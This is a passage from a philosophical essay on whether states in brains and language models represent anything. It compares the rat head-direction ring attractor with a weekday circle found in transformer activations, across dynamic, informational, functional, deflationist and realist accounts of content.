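On the second view, a state has content only if a circuit both holds and updates it, so the weekday circle in a forward pass represents nothing. Artificial networks can still meet this requirement. Langdon and colleagues describe recurrent networks trained to do path integration. The connections of any one unit look random, but sorting the units by function and averaging over them reveals local excitation and broad inhibition, as in the hand-built attractor models. The second view gives as much reason to attribute content to such a network as to the rat. The transformer doesn't meet the requirement because it has no loop, although some of its layers may push slightly disturbed activations back into a stable region.

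The separate arguments are less serious. The worry about projections applies to the weekday circle, since Engels and colleagues had to choose a plane to plot it in. But researchers can answer it without finding an attractor, because they have every weight of the models they study and can repeat a run exactly with one change, which neuroscientists cannot do with a rat. Gurnee and colleagues have already answered it for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where their interventions showed that the model relies on the count.

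Persistence without input is harder to find in transformers. The prompt is available throughout a forward pass, so no state has to outlast its cause. But a prompt that asks for the day two days after Monday doesn't contain the word "Wednesday", so a state for Wednesday would stand in for something the input never mentions. Whether this counts depends on whether "absent" means that a signal has stopped or only that the thing itself isn't there.

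A model that writes at length does have a kind of loop, since each word it produces becomes input to the next pass. Given a list of turns, it could write down the new heading after each one, and so hold a value and update it. But that value would be held in the written text, and any circular feature inside the model would only help compute the next heading.

The argument from moves requires an operation that takes the state for any day to the state for the day $n$ days later, for every $n$. A transformer could implement this operation in full in a few layers, without feedback.

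### Plants, maps and a toy car

Morgan's best-known examples come from plants, and they suggest that the required dynamics are very easy to have. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turn overnight to face where the sun will rise, and the plant's internal clock keeps this up for several days without sunlight. *Arabidopsis* plants use their clocks to prepare chemical defences against insects, also without needing light. Such a clock corresponds to the cycle of day and night, daylight keeps it in step, and the plant's success depends on the match. The clock also keeps running when its input stops, and its progress mirrors the Earth's rotation. It seems to have everything the second view values in the head-direction ring, even though plants have no brain.

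Morgan concludes that structural representations are not distinctively mental. He does not deny that they are representations, and this is the best place to begin a reply. The claim was that the rat's ring is about heading and can be wrong, which doesn't require the rat to think about its heading. A plant's clock can be wrong too. If a gardener kept the plant under lamps on a shifted schedule and then put it outside, its leaves would turn at the wrong hour.

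Not every network with feedback has such dynamics. *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* (2000) reports that holding a graded memory of eye position is not a generic property of the architecture, and that its model neurons did so only after careful design. A plant's clock also does less than the ring, because it advances at its own pace, with daylight to correct it, whereas the ring has to follow turns of any size in either direction.

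However, Morgan also describes a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors have lived without sunlight for millions of years. It still has an internal clock that helps regulate its metabolism, but the clock's 47-hour period matches nothing outside the fish. The rhythm sustains itself but isn't about the day. So dynamics cannot be enough for content, and the second view must add a connection with the world that the dynamics don't supply.

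The printed map raises the opposite difficulty, since it represents a town but has no dynamics. Morgan answers that a map has people to interpret it. It is hard to see how anything could exploit a resemblance in how a thing looks without a reader, but a mechanism can directly exploit a resemblance in how a thing works. Morgan's example, from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, is Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like a tide but work like one in the respects that matter. The brain has no reader inside it, so its representations have to be more like the tide predictor than the map.

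This answer is good but limited, as another of Ramsey's examples shows. A toy car has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which steers the car along an S-shaped road. Nobody reads the groove, and it never changes. Something that moves has to use the groove, but no mechanism holds its shape against disturbance or updates it. If the groove represents the road, as Ramsey thinks, then a state can have content without the dynamics that the second view requires.

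The toy car example doesn't justify rejecting the view altogether. Heading changes from moment to moment, so a state that represents *current* heading must change with it. In the dark, only adding up turns can make it do so, which makes the dynamics necessary for this content. The order of the weekdays never changes, and a transformer can store it in fixed weights, much as the car stores the road in its groove. But a claim that the weekday circle tracks what day it is now would fail, because no mechanism updates the circle at midnight.

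## Third view: content needs contact with the world or a history of selection

The cavefish's clock keeps running, but its period matches nothing outside the fish. If a surgeon cut a rat's head-direction ring off from the eyes and inner ear, the bump would likewise persist but would soon be unrelated to the direction of the head.

On the informational account, a state is about whatever it reliably carries information about, so the signals that reach the ring matter most. On the related functional account, a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to track or guide, so the ring's history matters most.

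### What a state carries information about

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it. The philosopher Fred Dretske made this idea precise, and Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition. A state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if and only if, in the right background conditions, $p$ is certain given $s$. Other philosophers ask only that the state make $p$ more likely:

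$$P(p \mid s) = 1 \quad \text{(Dretske)} \qquad\qquad P(p \mid s) > P(p) \quad \text{(the weaker version)}$$

If we divide all headings into eight 45° sectors, a blind guess at the rat's sector will be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Suppose that in a familiar, lit room the bump indicates the right sector 99 per cent of the time. It then easily meets the weaker condition, and it meets Dretske's if we count good light and a familiar room among the background conditions and ignore the occasional failure. In the dark the bump drifts, so its accuracy might fall to 60 per cent after some minutes. Once accuracy reaches 12.5 per cent, the bump carries no information about heading.

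Turn signals from the inner ear move the bump but don't correct its errors. A bump that is 30° off is still 30° off after a turn, and only a landmark can remove the error. The first view left open which position on the ring goes with which heading, since a circle can be rotated or flipped and still match another circle. Turn signals rule out the mirror image, because left and right turns move the bump in opposite directions, and landmarks fix which position goes with which heading.

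But the informational account has trouble explaining error. In the standard example, which Millière and Buckner (2026) give in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies or bees, so it is never mistaken when a bee causes it.

The ring has the same problem. In a room whose only landmark is a white card on the north wall, the bump sits at a certain position whenever the rat faces the card. If an experimenter moves the card to the east wall, the bump will sit at the same position when the rat faces east. We want to say that the ring is now wrong by 90°, but on a simple causal account the position just means "north, or east if somebody has moved the card", so the ring is right.

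Dretske answered that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period. If the rat learned the room while the card was on the north wall, that position on the ring means north, and it can be wrong later. But it is hard to say when the period ends for an animal that keeps learning, and we can't work that out from the idea of carrying information alone.

### What a state is for

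The functional account explains error the way we explain a bad heart. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. Philosophers who extend this idea to representation include Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Shea.

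Some cells in the visual cortex detect edges. In Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion, people see the edges of a triangle that nobody has drawn, and some of these cells respond as if the edges were there. The cells exist because they helped our ancestors detect real edges, so on the functional account they misrepresent the drawing. An animal that flees from ten shadows for every real predator may do better than one that waits to be sure, and its alarm state still has the function of detecting predators even though it is usually wrong.

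Functional theorists do not always agree on what a state represents. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. Millikan looks at what the frog's visual state is used for and concludes that it is about food. Neander looks at what the state has the function of responding to, which gives something closer to "small, dark and moving". Shea asks which outcomes explain why the behaviour became stable. As Williams explains, Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise behaviour: natural selection, a contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Snapping at dark specks persisted because the specks tended to be flies, or something nutritious, so a frog that catches a lead pellet has failed.

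The head-direction ring is an easier case than the frog. Turn signals and many landmarks all move the bump, and what they share is that they are guides to heading. The ring also helps the animal find its way only if the bump matches the heading. When the experimenter moves the card, the rat will set off in the wrong direction, and the ring has failed at its function. A bump that has drifted until it carries no information has failed too. On the informational account it has no content, though it is the clearest case of the ring being wrong.

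A drawback of this solution is that two physically identical rings could differ in content. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact copy of a living rat. The copy's ring would work exactly like the original's, and recordings from the two brains would not differ. But on most functional accounts, the copy's ring would have no content because it has no history.

### The octopus

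Models that learn only from text seem to do badly on both accounts. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment about an octopus, which the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. In Williams's retelling, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place. The replies may be good enough to fool A, but Bender and Koller think it obvious that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it can't connect the word with coconuts. They think a model that learns only from text is in the same position.

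Williams points out that Bender and Koller asked whether the model understands language, which is a different question from whether its internal states represent anything.

The argument is also weaker on the informational account, because the octopus is linked to coconuts through A. Suppose there are coconuts on A's beach on half of all days, and A mentions them on 60 per cent of those days and on 20 per cent of the others. When the word arrives, the probability that there are coconuts rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the word puts the octopus into a particular state, that state carries information about coconuts in the weaker sense.

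Williams sees a serious obstacle to relying on such links, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, possible or invented. For example, people write "Monday" on every day of the week, so a model's state for "Monday" carries a great deal of information about the word and hardly any about what day it is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) is the fullest defence of content in language models on this third view, reply that people depend on indirect links too. In a preprint of the paper, they observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about it because they have heard or read about it. People also don't learn what a university or a democracy is through causal contact with a building or a document.

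Weekdays are an even better example than uranium, because people can't sense which day it is and have to learn it from calendars and from each other. But people can check again tomorrow, and a text-bound model cannot. In a summary of the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a language model's complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case.

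On the functional account, whether the octopus's messages have content depends on why it keeps sending them. If it succeeds whenever its messages sound like B's, coconuts play no part in its success. But suppose A asks which fruits are safe to eat, and sends an angry message whenever the advice makes A ill. If the octopus learns from these messages, its advice will change because of facts about fruit, even though it has never seen any. The corresponding question about a language model is what its training rewards.

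### What training rewards

Language models learn in up to two stages, and Williams argues that these give them different tasks. In pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is

$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the loss smaller. Statistically likely text is often true, but the loss depends only on what somebody wrote.

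For many models, people then compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, for instance the more helpful or more honest, so an answer can be rejected because it is false. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the reward for further training.

Williams illustrates the difference with a model that gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while most people haven't heard and keep writing "Warsaw". The model's answer is then a mistake if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

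Suppose 95 per cent of new texts still complete the sentence with "Warsaw" and 5 per cent with "Kraków". A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average loss of about 0.20, while a model that assigns 95 per cent to "Kraków", the true answer, has an average loss of about 2.85. So more pretraining on the new texts would push the second model back towards the wrong answer.

Human feedback may not do better. If the people who judge the answers haven't heard about Kraków either, they will also reward "Warsaw". Judges directly reward agreement with their own beliefs, so truth is the reason for the reward only if they check the answer or already know it. A frog's stomach doesn't have this problem, since a lead pellet contains no food whatever anybody believes. The worry is small for the order of the weekdays, because practically every judge knows that Tuesday follows Monday.

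Williams leaves open that pretraining can produce states about more than text. A model might keep track of real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write about them, even when it has to imitate somebody who is bad at geography. One part of the system would then have the job of matching the world, even though the task of the whole system concerns text. Millière and Buckner similarly warn that a model trained to predict tokens doesn't necessarily do only that. But they think next-token prediction most clearly selects for states that track features of language, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

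That example also gives them a way to look for error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the state that normally carries the subject's number is at its value for "plural". If it is, and if shifting it to "singular" corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from an error in that state. But the test assumes that the state is supposed to track the subject's number, and only an account of its function can justify that assumption.

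### Whether gradient descent selects anything

All of this takes for granted that training is the sort of process that can give a state a function. There is a good objection to that. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, some of which leave more descendants than others. Training usually has a single model and no competitors. The method it uses, gradient descent, works out for each weight $w$ whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss $L$, and then moves all the weights at once:

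$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The algorithm computes each change before the new weight has had any effect. Hearts are here because of what earlier hearts did, but it seems that a weight is what it is because of a calculation.

A small example shows why this objection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model has to predict a number that is 1 or −1 at random. It has two inputs, one that always equals the number and one that is 1 or −1 at random, independently of the number. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and its loss is the square of its error. Both weights start at 0. Under gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, averaging over many examples, the weight on the useful input goes to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and continues towards 1, while the weight on the useless input stays at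 0.

One connection is strong and the other absent because only the first input carried information about the right answer. Each step also depends on how well the weights from the previous step performed. If the useful weight overshot to 1.2, the next step would bring it back down. So a weight's past effects on success explain its present value, as the functional account requires. The account doesn't require a population. A single rat that learns to press a lever for food has no competitors either, and learning from feedback is on Shea's list.

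Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call it "less clear" that training involves the relevant kind of selection. In the preprint, they respond by comparing models with other artefacts, whose makers choose among many designs. This response seems weaker than the argument from learning, because if a model's functions came from its makers' choices, a critic could say that its contents were borrowed from the makers too, which Coelho Mollo and Millière want to deny. Goldstein and Levinstein also hold that training meets the selection condition.

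Part of the objection still holds. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but the noise is not their function. Training also produces by-products, and a circle in a model's activations might be one of them. Researchers can't infer a circle's function just from the fact that training produced it. They would have to show that it persisted because it helped to lower the loss or raise the reward.

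### Content without senses or a body

*The Vector Grounding Problem* combines the two accounts. It sets two conditions for a model's internal states to be about things outside language, independently of how people interpret them. The states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. The paper argues that language models can meet both without senses or a body.

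Text gives a model contact with the world, since people who live in the world wrote it. For the history of selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training that rewards factual accuracy. If judges rank answers purely by how true they are, and training makes the preferred answers more likely, then states survive training because they help the model get facts right. The model can still get many facts wrong, just as a rat's head-direction system can be wrong about the rat's heading.

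The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that human feedback is a marginal procedure and not what makes these models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a system impressive and what gives it content are separate questions, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated system could produce impressive results without having any content.

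Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model with limited capacity can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves alone. Researchers found directions in its activations that recorded which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When they changed the recorded state of one square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in some domains, because a game has strict rules and ordinary text doesn't.

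On this view, content depends so heavily on history that the swamp result holds for models too. If a randomly initialised model happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, its states would have no content, though a little further training could begin to give them some. This limits what interpretability can establish, because no experiment on the activations alone could distinguish the two models.

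It also explains Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that senses are not enough for content. CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, takes in images, but its training rewarded only correct matching. SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to plan its actions, has a body, but the success or failure of those actions never changed the language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière point instead to recent robot models whose training links what they see and do with whether they succeed, which connects their states more directly to the world.

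Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 posed the problem of how symbols get their meaning, rejects the whole approach. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, argues that grounding requires the ability to act in the world as well as to sense it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer is that connecting words to sensory states only connects one set of representations with another, and we still have to explain why the sensory states are about anything. This is a good answer to a requirement for sensors alone, but it is less effective against a requirement for action, because actions have consequences that can correct the system, and they themselves count such corrections as a source of content. However, they need only show that action isn't the sole source.

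Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects instead to their use of selection. The functional account became credible through cases like the frog, which goes hungry if its fly detector fails. Language models succeed or fail by producing acceptable language, and Cojocariu argues that any link with the world in their training belongs to the human judges. The judges do supply that link, but it doesn't follow that the model's states lack world-involving functions. A calendar program could reward answers about dates as well as a person could, and the states that survived would still owe their survival to getting the dates right. Cojocariu's point is stronger against claims about present links to the world, because a text-bound model's links lie mostly in the past, whereas the rat's ring constantly receives signals from its surroundings.

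For the weekday circle, the answer depends largely on how the model was trained. OpenAI released GPT-2 without training it on human ratings, so if its circle has a function, pretraining gave it that function. The circle would have to have persisted because it helped predict what people write, and the functional account doesn't settle whether it did so by matching the week itself or only the patterns in how people write about it. In a model also trained on human feedback, the weekday states could have acquired the function of getting dates right. For that, the feedback must have kept or changed those particular states because of the answers about days they helped produce, and it isn't enough that the judges valued accuracy in general.

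## Fourth view: the content claim was never secure, or is only a tool

The first three views assume that the brain's ring does represent heading, and disagree about what makes this so. Neuroscientists may be less sure than their vocabulary suggests. The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery gave neuroscientists and psychologists short descriptions of brain activity, and most were unsure whether to call it a representation. Favela and Machery concluded that the brain sciences should either reform the concept or drop it. Richmond (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, replied that this conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts.

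Some who doubt the concept of representation are deflationists, who treat it as a tool for explaining the brain and don't object to using it for transformers wherever it helps. Others are sceptics, who think that calling something a representation is a serious claim and that much of the evidence offered for such claims in neuroscience falls short.

### Content as a gloss

Egan starts with a machine that adds. Its physical states can be matched with numbers so that the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. Egan divides the matching into two steps. A realisation function $f_R$ sorts the physical states by their causal role, ignoring differences that don't matter to the machine's working, and an interpretation function $f_I$ assigns numbers to the results. If states $p_1$ and $p_2$ cause $p_3$, the machine adds when

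$$f_I\big(f_R(p_3)\big) = f_I\big(f_R(p_1)\big) + f_I\big(f_R(p_2)\big)$$

For the head-direction ring, $f_R$ groups firing patterns by the position of the bump, and $f_I$ assigns an angle to each group. A bump at 300° and a signal for a 90° turn produce a bump at 30°, so the ring adds angles on a circle.

This description includes nothing about heads. An engineer could build the eight-cell network and connect its turning signal to the dial of a safe, and the same equation would still describe the network. Egan calls the angles mathematical content, as distinct from cognitive content such as the direction of a rat's head.

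The scientific theory, which Egan calls the "theory proper", specifies the function that the circuit computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the circuit's normal surroundings, in which the bump's position usually matches the direction of the head. Egan holds that these facts are enough to explain why the rat finds its way and why it sometimes fails. Saying that the bump represents heading adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability we wanted to explain, the rat's knowing which way it faces.

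Egan's main argument for this is that nobody has found a natural relation that gives each state exactly one content. Functional theorists disagree about the content of the frog's visual state, and Egan holds that the choice of content depends on what we are explaining. "Fly" suits an account of how the frog fits into its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works.

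Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* applies the same reasoning to error and holds that mental states are accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. When an experimenter moves the white card and the rat heads 90° off course, the causal explanation is complete once we know that the bump followed the card and the rat followed the bump. Calling the bump mistaken only classifies the episode as a failure.

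Not every gloss will do. Egan points out that to interpret a system's states as stock prices, we would need the states to follow the market, and we would have to explain how the system uses them. By this standard, "Monday" could be a reasonable gloss for a place on the weekday circle, because the model's state follows the word and later layers may use it. "Today is Monday" would be a bad gloss, because the state doesn't follow the actual date.

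Egan is also a realist about vehicles. A theory posits representations only if it identifies states that play a causal role in the ability it explains, and a loop in a plot doesn't show that. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, use the theory of causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a neural network to implement a computation. The theory sets out when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. On Egan's view, the main thing to find out about the weekday circle is whether the network uses it to implement a computation. If researchers showed that a model adds days modulo 7, so that four days after Saturday comes out as Wednesday, Egan would say there is no further fact about whether its states are really about days.

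The philosopher William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists use ideas about what cells represent to search for the mechanism, rather than adding content after they find it. The discovery of place cells, for example, led them to look for other cells that carry spatial information. Egan replies that such ideas stand in for a theory that doesn't exist yet, and that the theoretical work is done once researchers know what makes head-direction cells fire and how the firing affects behaviour.

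A reader of Egan's blog post made the related point that a rat's brain activity correlates with countless things, so to decide which correlations belong in the theory, a scientist must already have some idea of what the activity is for. Egan answered that we may describe the ability we want to explain in terms of knowing and representing without using those terms in the explanation. That is fair, but it only partly answers the reader. The theory proper must still specify which surroundings are normal for the rat, and this is close to specifying when the bump is right.

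### The world as a model of the brain

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, also treats talk of representation as a tool, but refuses to define representation. If you found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it works, you would probably describe its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. Thinking of the states as representing numbers lets you use the structure of arithmetic or logic as a model of the machine's causal structure.

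The model can also come from the physical world. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, calculated the motions of the sun and moon. Researchers work out what its gears do by asking which astronomical relationships they represent, so in effect they use the heavens as a model of the gears.

On this account, neuroscientists do the same with the brain. Suppose a mouse runs three metres east and four metres north, then takes the shortest way home. Home is five metres away, 37° west of south. This is a fact about the ground, but it also describes what the mouse's brain had to work out. If the brain reaches the answer by keeping a running total of the distances and directions, the geometry of the path also describes the brain's intermediate steps.

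Richmond expects the strategy to work best when the ability in question concerns something outside the system, such as getting home, and when the system is complex and evolution or design has fitted it to deal with its surroundings. The strategy can also work without evolution or design, and neither guarantees that it will.

The four differences between the ring and the transformer then affect only how well the strategy works. Because the ring sums turns one at a time, the geometry of turning models each state it passes through. If a transformer receives a written list of turns, we may be able to use the same geometry to predict its final answer but learn little about the steps that lead to it. For a question about weekdays, the calendar would be a good model of the transformer if its intermediate states stood for the starting day and the offset, and a poorer one if the transformer only associated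 certain questions with certain answers.

Richmond treats misrepresentation as a form of idealisation. Scientists model the successes and set aside most failures as aberrations, unless the failures form a revealing pattern. For instance, people often see faces in electrical sockets, and researchers can learn something from this about how face recognition works. Likewise, if a language model's wrong answers were usually one day out, the errors would be worth modelling, because they would suggest that neighbouring days are close together in its calculation.

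Richmond doesn't regard this as anti-realism. An ecologist can truthfully say that fish numbers fell because trees were lost, even though biologists tend to agree that no single thing makes something a tree. Neuroscientists can likewise say true things about the bump and its effects without settling what makes something a representation.

This also helps with a standard objection to Egan. Critics such as Ramsey argue that deflationism is unstable. Either the status of being a representation is trivial, and Egan might as well deny that the brain has representations, or it is substantial, and Egan is a realist after all. Richmond avoids the choice by making no claim about the status. As a result, we can't use his account to determine whether the weekday circle would be about anything if nobody were trying to explain the model, only whether thinking of it as being about something helps.

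### Links in a causal chain

Sceptics think the status is a real question that neuroscientists have answered too easily. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, organise the evidence neuroscientists usually give under four criteria: a neural response should be sensitive to a feature of the world, specific to it, invariant when other things change, and functional, meaning that the brain uses it. Head-direction cells seem to do well, since they respond to heading, they respond in the same way wherever the animal is, and other circuits use their output.

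Krakauer and Ramsey object that a state could meet such criteria and still be only a link in a causal chain. The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, is a useful test. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam. The arms' angle is sensitive to the engine's speed, is unaffected by who stokes the boiler, and controls the valve. Egan reports that philosophers disagree about whether the angle represents the speed. Ramsey thinks it doesn't, as with the sensor in the automatic tap.

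Krakauer and Ramsey's higher standard, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise it, concerns how further computations consume the state. *Consume* must mean more than *respond to*, since the governor's valve responds to the arms. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes a state's influence on outward behaviour from its influence on other parts of the system. It also notes that researchers found the neural activity that helps a frog detect prey without settling that activity's format or content. Evidence that a state affects behaviour can therefore leave open what, if anything, the state is about.

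The ring could meet the stricter standard. To keep track of its position, a rat has to combine its heading with its speed. If it runs at 20 centimetres a second in a direction 60° north of east, after a second it is 10 centimetres further east and about 17 centimetres further north. A circuit that works this out has to treat the bump's position as an angle, and the same angle must give different results at different speeds. Krakauer and Ramsey would want evidence that the brain uses the bump in this way. For the weekday circle, the equivalent requirement, discussed under the first view, is that later layers use the arrangement of the days.

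Krakauer may want to go further. In a short statement of his position, he reserves representation mainly for human deliberation, such as thinking about black holes or imagining Narnia. He thinks most intelligent behaviour doesn't need it. An arctic fox, for example, gets by without wondering what ice is. On this view, a rat's navigation would probably not involve representations even if its brain combined heading and speed exactly as described. Fluent answers about weekdays wouldn't settle whether a language model has representations either, because that would depend on whether it deliberates.

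Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think it is too early for stricter standards. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, they argue that nobody yet knows which properties of the brain will explain cognition, so it makes sense for scientists to use the word "representation" liberally. This is a good reason not to ban the word, but it gives little support for carrying conclusions from one system to another, since the word may mean different things in the two cases.

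### A structure that is never all there

Another sceptical argument concerns structural representations in particular. Some philosophers hope to include them among the parts of a mechanism, which scientists can observe and manipulate. To be a structural representation, something in the brain must have a structural correspondence with its target that guides behaviour, as on the first view. It must also work when the target is absent and allow the system to detect errors.

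Maps on the surface of the brain, such as the map of the body in the region for touch, are one candidate. But it is hard to show that the layout itself guides behaviour. In one experiment, researchers connected infrared sensors to the touch region of rats' brains, and the rats learned to use them. This changed both the map and its sensory input, so the result doesn't show what the layout alone contributes.

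Activation spaces have a different problem. An activation space contains every pattern of activity that a population of cells can produce, but the population produces only one of them at a time, and the parts of a mechanism must all be present while it works. If neither candidate qualifies, philosophers must give up either the claim that the brain contains structural representations or the claim that these representations are ordinary parts of mechanisms.

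The head-direction ring seems vulnerable to this argument because its loop appears only when researchers combine recordings from many moments. But the connections between the cells all exist at once, and researchers have mapped them in the fruit fly. So the wiring could be the structure that corresponds to the circle of headings, with the bump marking a position on it.

A similar reply applies to the transformer. Researchers plot the weekday circle from activations on many texts, but the weights that produce it are always there. A prompt that lists all seven days puts seven weekday vectors into the residual stream together. The argument therefore gives no reason to accept content in the brain's ring and reject it in the transformer's circle.

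### The realist reply

Realists hold that content is part of the explanation, because animals succeed when their states are accurate and fail when those states are inaccurate. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends this view by accepting Egan's conditions and arguing that content sometimes meets them. The first condition is that scientists identify states partly by their content, so that a change of content would change what the system does or how it does it. The second is that something other than the scientists' convenience determines the content.

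Heemskerk's example is a study of face recognition by the neuroscientists Le Chang and Doris Tsao. Heemskerk argues that content in this case depends on two relations, encoding and decoding, which are constrained by what the system itself can distinguish and read out. A state might be about a face or merely about two dots above a curved line. If the state differs between two people's faces, the second description is too coarse because it fits both, even if scientists find it convenient.

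The same reasoning applies to the ring. Suppose a room has a white card on its north wall. The same cells fire when a rat faces north from the middle of the room, where it is facing the card, and from a corner, where it is not. The ring's responses therefore support reading the bump's position as heading and rule out reading it as "facing the card".

Heemskerk defends content only in certain studies, and the reasoning can't separate two things that always occur together. It still weakens Egan's claim that the choice of content is always pragmatic. Content also explains the rat's mistake when the card moves, as it did on the functional account. Egan can explain the mistake too, by appealing to normal surroundings. But the rat's learning and its success in finding food help determine which surroundings are normal, so the standard of accuracy doesn't come only from the theorist.

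A deflationist could still say that talk of content is a useful simplification. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) similarly argues that the most relevant cause of a sensory response is the object in the environment, and that scientists can leave out the steps in between. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* replies that the simplification is at best a side effect. Behaviour depends on relations between things in the world and states of the system, and both can take many physical forms.

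*The physics of representation* extends realism to artificial networks. It argues that any system that behaves adaptively must contain states with systematic relations to the world, because there are too many combinations of features to memorise. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations. This is a good argument that a language model contains some states of this kind, but it doesn't apply well to the weekday circle. Seven days and thirty offsets give only 210 questions, which a model could easily memorise.

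To defend the claim that the circle has content, a realist would need evidence like the evidence about the rat in the corner. If the state for "Monday" also appeared when a text contained "the day after Sunday", then "the word *Monday*" would be too narrow a description of what the state is about. That conclusion would depend on the model's responses, not on which description researchers found useful.

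## What the claim about heading rested on

A realist about the weekday circle would want evidence of a state that stays at the same point on the circle while the surrounding words change. Neuroscientists had evidence of that kind for head-direction cells from the beginning. But "the ring represents heading" combines several claims: that the activity varies along one dimension, that this dimension is an angle, that the angle is the direction of the head rather than of some landmark, that the animal uses the activity, and that the activity can misrepresent heading. The evidence for these claims came from different experiments over about thirty years, and only some of it concerned attractors.

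### Recordings in a grey cylinder

The first detailed recordings come from Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats. I*. Rats searched a grey cylinder 76 cm across for food pellets, which the experimenters threw in so that the rats would visit every part of the floor. The only deliberate landmark was a white card covering 100° of the wall. Each rat carried a red light above its nose and a green one 8 cm behind it. A camera located both lights sixty times a second, and the line between them gave the direction of the head.

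Taube and colleagues recorded 239 cells in the postsubiculum, an area next to the hippocampus, in 16 rats. Of these, 61 were head-direction cells, and they measured 24 of them closely. An average cell fired about 40 times a second at its preferred direction, and its rate fell in a straight line on either side to almost nothing about 42° away. Such a cell fires at half its peak rate when the head is 21° to either side of the preferred direction, so you can't tell from its rate alone which side the head is on. A second cell with a different preferred direction can resolve the ambiguity. The preferred directions of the 24 cells were spread evenly around the circle, so the population could in principle specify any heading.

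A head-direction cell fired at its preferred direction whether the rat was eating, grooming, walking or sitting still. The position of the trunk made no difference, and a turn of the neck was enough to start the cell firing. These findings count against the possibility that the cells were following something merely correlated with heading, such as the rat's posture or behavior.

The most serious rival explanation was that the cells signalled the direction from the rat to the card. Suppose a cell fired when the rat faced the middle of the card, on the east wall. Its preferred direction would be due east at the centre of the cylinder, 38° south of east at a spot 30 cm north of the centre, and 38° north of east at a spot 30 cm south of the centre. The preferred direction would therefore differ by about 77° between the last two spots. Taube and colleagues divided the floor into twelve sections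 and found that each cell's preferred direction varied only slightly from one section to the next, as it should if the cells signalled heading.

In the companion study, *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) moved the card round the wall, and the cells' preferred directions moved by nearly the same angle. Three decades later, *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers* reported much the same for most of 30 cells in five rats after a 90° turn of the card. The card strongly influences the cells, so one might again suspect that they just respond to it.

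Removing the card tested that suspicion. Cells that detected the card should have gone quiet, but these cells kept their peak firing rates and tuning widths. In 8 of 13 cells the preferred direction shifted by at least 24°. The researchers twice recorded a pair of cells at once, and both cells in each pair shifted by the same angle after every change. The researchers concluded that the firing was "not a simple sensory response to visual cues" and that it represented something more abstract about the animal's relationship with its environment. Two pairs are very few, but they already suggested that the cells were linked and that only their shared reference direction had moved.

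### The claim came before the attractor

Neuroscientists were using the word "represents" in 1990, before anyone had a ring attractor model of head-direction cells. Theorists proposed the first such models in the mid-1990s. In 2017, Kim, Rouault and colleagues still wrote in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* that nobody knew whether the brain used such networks.

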